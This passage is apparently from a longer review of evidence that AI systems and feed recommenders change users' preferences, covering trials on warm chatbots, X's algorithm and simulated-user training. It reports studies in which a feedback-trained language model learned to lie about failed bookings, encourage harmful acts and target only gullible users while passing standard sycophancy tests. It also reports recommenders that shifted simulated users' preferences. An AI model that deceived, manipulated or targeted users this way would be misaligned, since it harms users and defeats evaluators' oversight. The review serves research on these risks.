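People's desire for more of an AI can also diverge from how much they like it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made a language model warmer or colder by adding a pattern to its internal activity. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship with the user. In the first session, users rated the warm versions 11 points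 out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet users of the warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and reported 5.8 points more interest in future AI companionship. They were no better off on measures of emotional or social health.

The researchers set the warmth themselves, so no training objective produced these effects. The ratings suggest that a system trained on first impressions would become warm because of the 11-point lead. Training over a longer horizon would favour warmth less, because at the rates Kirk and colleagues measured, the lead would disappear about eleven sessions after the trial ended, though nobody checked whether the trend continued. A system rewarded for return visits might stay warm well beyond that, provided that people act on the interest they report.

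One fixed utility function can fit even this pattern. In Stigler and Becker's model, a heroin user also takes more while enjoying it less, because the state includes past use. Cross-evaluation would need additional data, such as people's answers in the first week about how they would view becoming attached by the fourth week.

Kirk and colleagues found that a system's memory of its user mostly made no difference to its influence. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice daily for five days, with or without personalisation. Several of the changes they saw came mainly from repeated exposure. All three groups used an AI, so a change common to all of them could also be drift. Neither study used a model trained to change the user by drawing on what it remembered, so neither can show what a system with that incentive would do.

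### Recommenders tested on real users

Social media feeds give stronger evidence that the changes can last. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid active US users of X to keep either the platform's algorithmic feed or a newest-first feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The main sample had 4,965 people. Some had to switch feeds and others kept the one they had, which gives separate estimates for turning the algorithm on and turning it off. The effects, in percentage points, were:

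| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party didn't change in either case.

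Exogenous drift can't explain the first column, because the assignment was random. It is unclear whether the algorithm's objective rewarded the shift in opinions. The algorithm plainly favoured engaging posts, since those it selected had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the newest-first feed, and turning it on made people use X more. But the study doesn't show that people used X more because their opinions had changed. The algorithm may have promoted conservative activists because their posts got reactions, and changed opinions as a side effect.

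The lasting part of the change may be in which accounts people follow, rather than in their minds. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them. In their newest-first feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 60% higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. In a DR-MDP, the list of accounts someone follows is part of the state of the world, s, not θ. A person with fixed tastes would keep seeing those posts until they edited the list.

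This also complicates the choice of an inaction policy. Someone who returns to a newest-first feed still follows the accounts that the algorithm introduced, so the feed doesn't show what they would have seen without the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this partly explains why an earlier study that turned off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. One weakness of their own comparison is that people had chosen their original feed, and those who opted out of the algorithm may react to it differently from those who never did.

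Influencing people doesn't necessarily increase a system's reward. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down in X users' feeds. On an anger scale, more exposure raised users' anger while they used the feed by about 5 points, and less exposure lowered it by about 5 points. Neither effect outlasted the experiment, and the number of daily sessions didn't measurably change. An AI rewarded for sessions could therefore have made these users angrier, but the experiment detected no increase in reward from doing so.

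*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from their changed behaviour and rearranged their feeds, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. This resembles the AI that shows Bob conspiracy content once while exploring and then keeps showing it. In the experiment, though, the change could have persisted in the recommender's estimates even if users' tastes had stayed the same.

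### Did the preferences change, or only the answers?

Most of these trials rely on what people report, which can change even if their preferences stay the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) separated reports from preferences by giving people a fixed reward function. Participants learned to score a driving game in which, for example, each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. They then looked at pairs of short paths and said which was better.

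The right answer depends on what "better" means. Suppose the goal is five moves away. One path spends three moves going the wrong way and picks up a coin, while the other spends three moves going towards the goal:

| Path | Points so far | Best final total from there | Shortfall from the best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong way, with coin | −2 | 40 | 5 |
| Towards the goal | −3 | 45 | 0 |

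Someone who compares the points earned so far will choose the first path, and someone who compares shortfalls (called regret) will choose the second, even though both use the same reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues moved people from one way of answering to the other by displaying the points or the regret beside each path, with about 40 people in each group. Teaching people to calculate one of them also worked, but only the training on points carried over to a new game. Rewording the question worked in some settings but not in others.

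The study had a benign aim, which was to make people's answers fit the assumptions of the algorithm that learns from them. But it reveals a problem with how the DR-MDP defines R_θ, as whatever the best reward-learning technique infers. A technique that assumes people compare the points scored so far can infer different reward functions from the two groups, and so record different values of θ, even though both groups used the same scoring rules. An assistant could exploit this by asking for a thumbs-up whenever its answer was polite. Its ratings might then rise even though what its users wanted had not changed.

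An AI that maximises ratings gains equally from changing what people want and from changing only how they answer. But someone who has only learned to answer differently has no new wishes that might compete with the old ones, and the remedy is to ask a better question. The participants were judging a score that the researchers had given them, however, so the study can't show how easily people's answers stop matching their own wishes.

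Behaviour that takes time or effort is better evidence than a questionnaire. At the end of the four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues let people spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. But warm versions as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones, so this measure supports the reported attachment only in part. Following an account on X is also behaviour, but it takes almost no effort. The evidence for the value shifts that Rahman and colleagues found comes only from a questionnaire.

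### What training on simulated users shows

Researchers can train a system on simulated users until it does harm, and see exactly what it was rewarded for. An early example, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), by Evans and Kasirzadeh, applied ordinary Q-learning to a simple media recommender. The recommender learned to maximise its long-term reward by shifting its simulated users' preferences. This shows that a standard algorithm can find such a strategy, but because the researchers wrote the rules by which those preferences changed, it does not show that the strategy would work on real audiences.

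Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, moved the question to language models. They took a safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The objective was approval over one or two turns. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings, but most of it doesn't require anyone's preferences to change:

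| Setting | What the model learned to do | A simpler model that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted approval | A fixed reward function that the thumbs-up misreports |
| Booking a trip | Claim that a failed booking had gone through | A fixed reward function and a false belief |
| Political questions | Agree with extreme opinions | A fixed liking for agreement |
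| Advice on a risky action | Leave out the harms, so that the user would try it | A factored MDP: the advice changes the user's state, which changes later ratings |

The model benefits from what happens to the user afterwards only in the last setting, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training was too unstable to make the models any more harmful, so the experiments can't test what Carroll and colleagues say about longer horizons.

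In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning willing to reward harmful encouragement, and described most of these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The most worrying result is that the model learned to encourage harm with them and behave well with everyone else. It could tell them apart without the word "gullible", using other differences in the users' descriptions. These users were susceptible before the conversation began, so the model was sorting people by a trait it didn't cause. A reward function that differs between people but never changes is enough to explain this.

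Such targeting is hard to catch. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users looked no worse than the original. Mixing in safety data did little to stop the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but after filtering in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of the trip.

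So the best evidence that training rewards manipulation mostly doesn't involve changing preferences. For that, an older simulation is more informative. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Carroll, compares recommenders trained with and without a penalty for shifting users' preferences. It scores each by several versions of the same simulated user:

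| Whose preferences do the scoring | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the user would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without a penalty does better on the real-time objective (the first row) but much worse on the other two. Neither simpler model can explain its scores. If users' preferences drifted in the same way under any recommender, the first and third rows would match, and if each user had a single fixed reward function, all three would. The penalty also worked when the recommender trained on an estimated model of the users, with the penalised recommender scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. But the estimates made the unpenalised recommender look less harmful than it was, giving it 1.28 instead of −0.08 by users' initial preferences.

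Researchers can look up what a user would have wanted in a simulation, but they have to find it out in a trial with real people. They can estimate the third row for the average user by using a randomly assigned comparison group. Estimating the second row requires asking people at the outset how they would rate what they will be shown later, and none of the trials on real users described above is reported to have done this.
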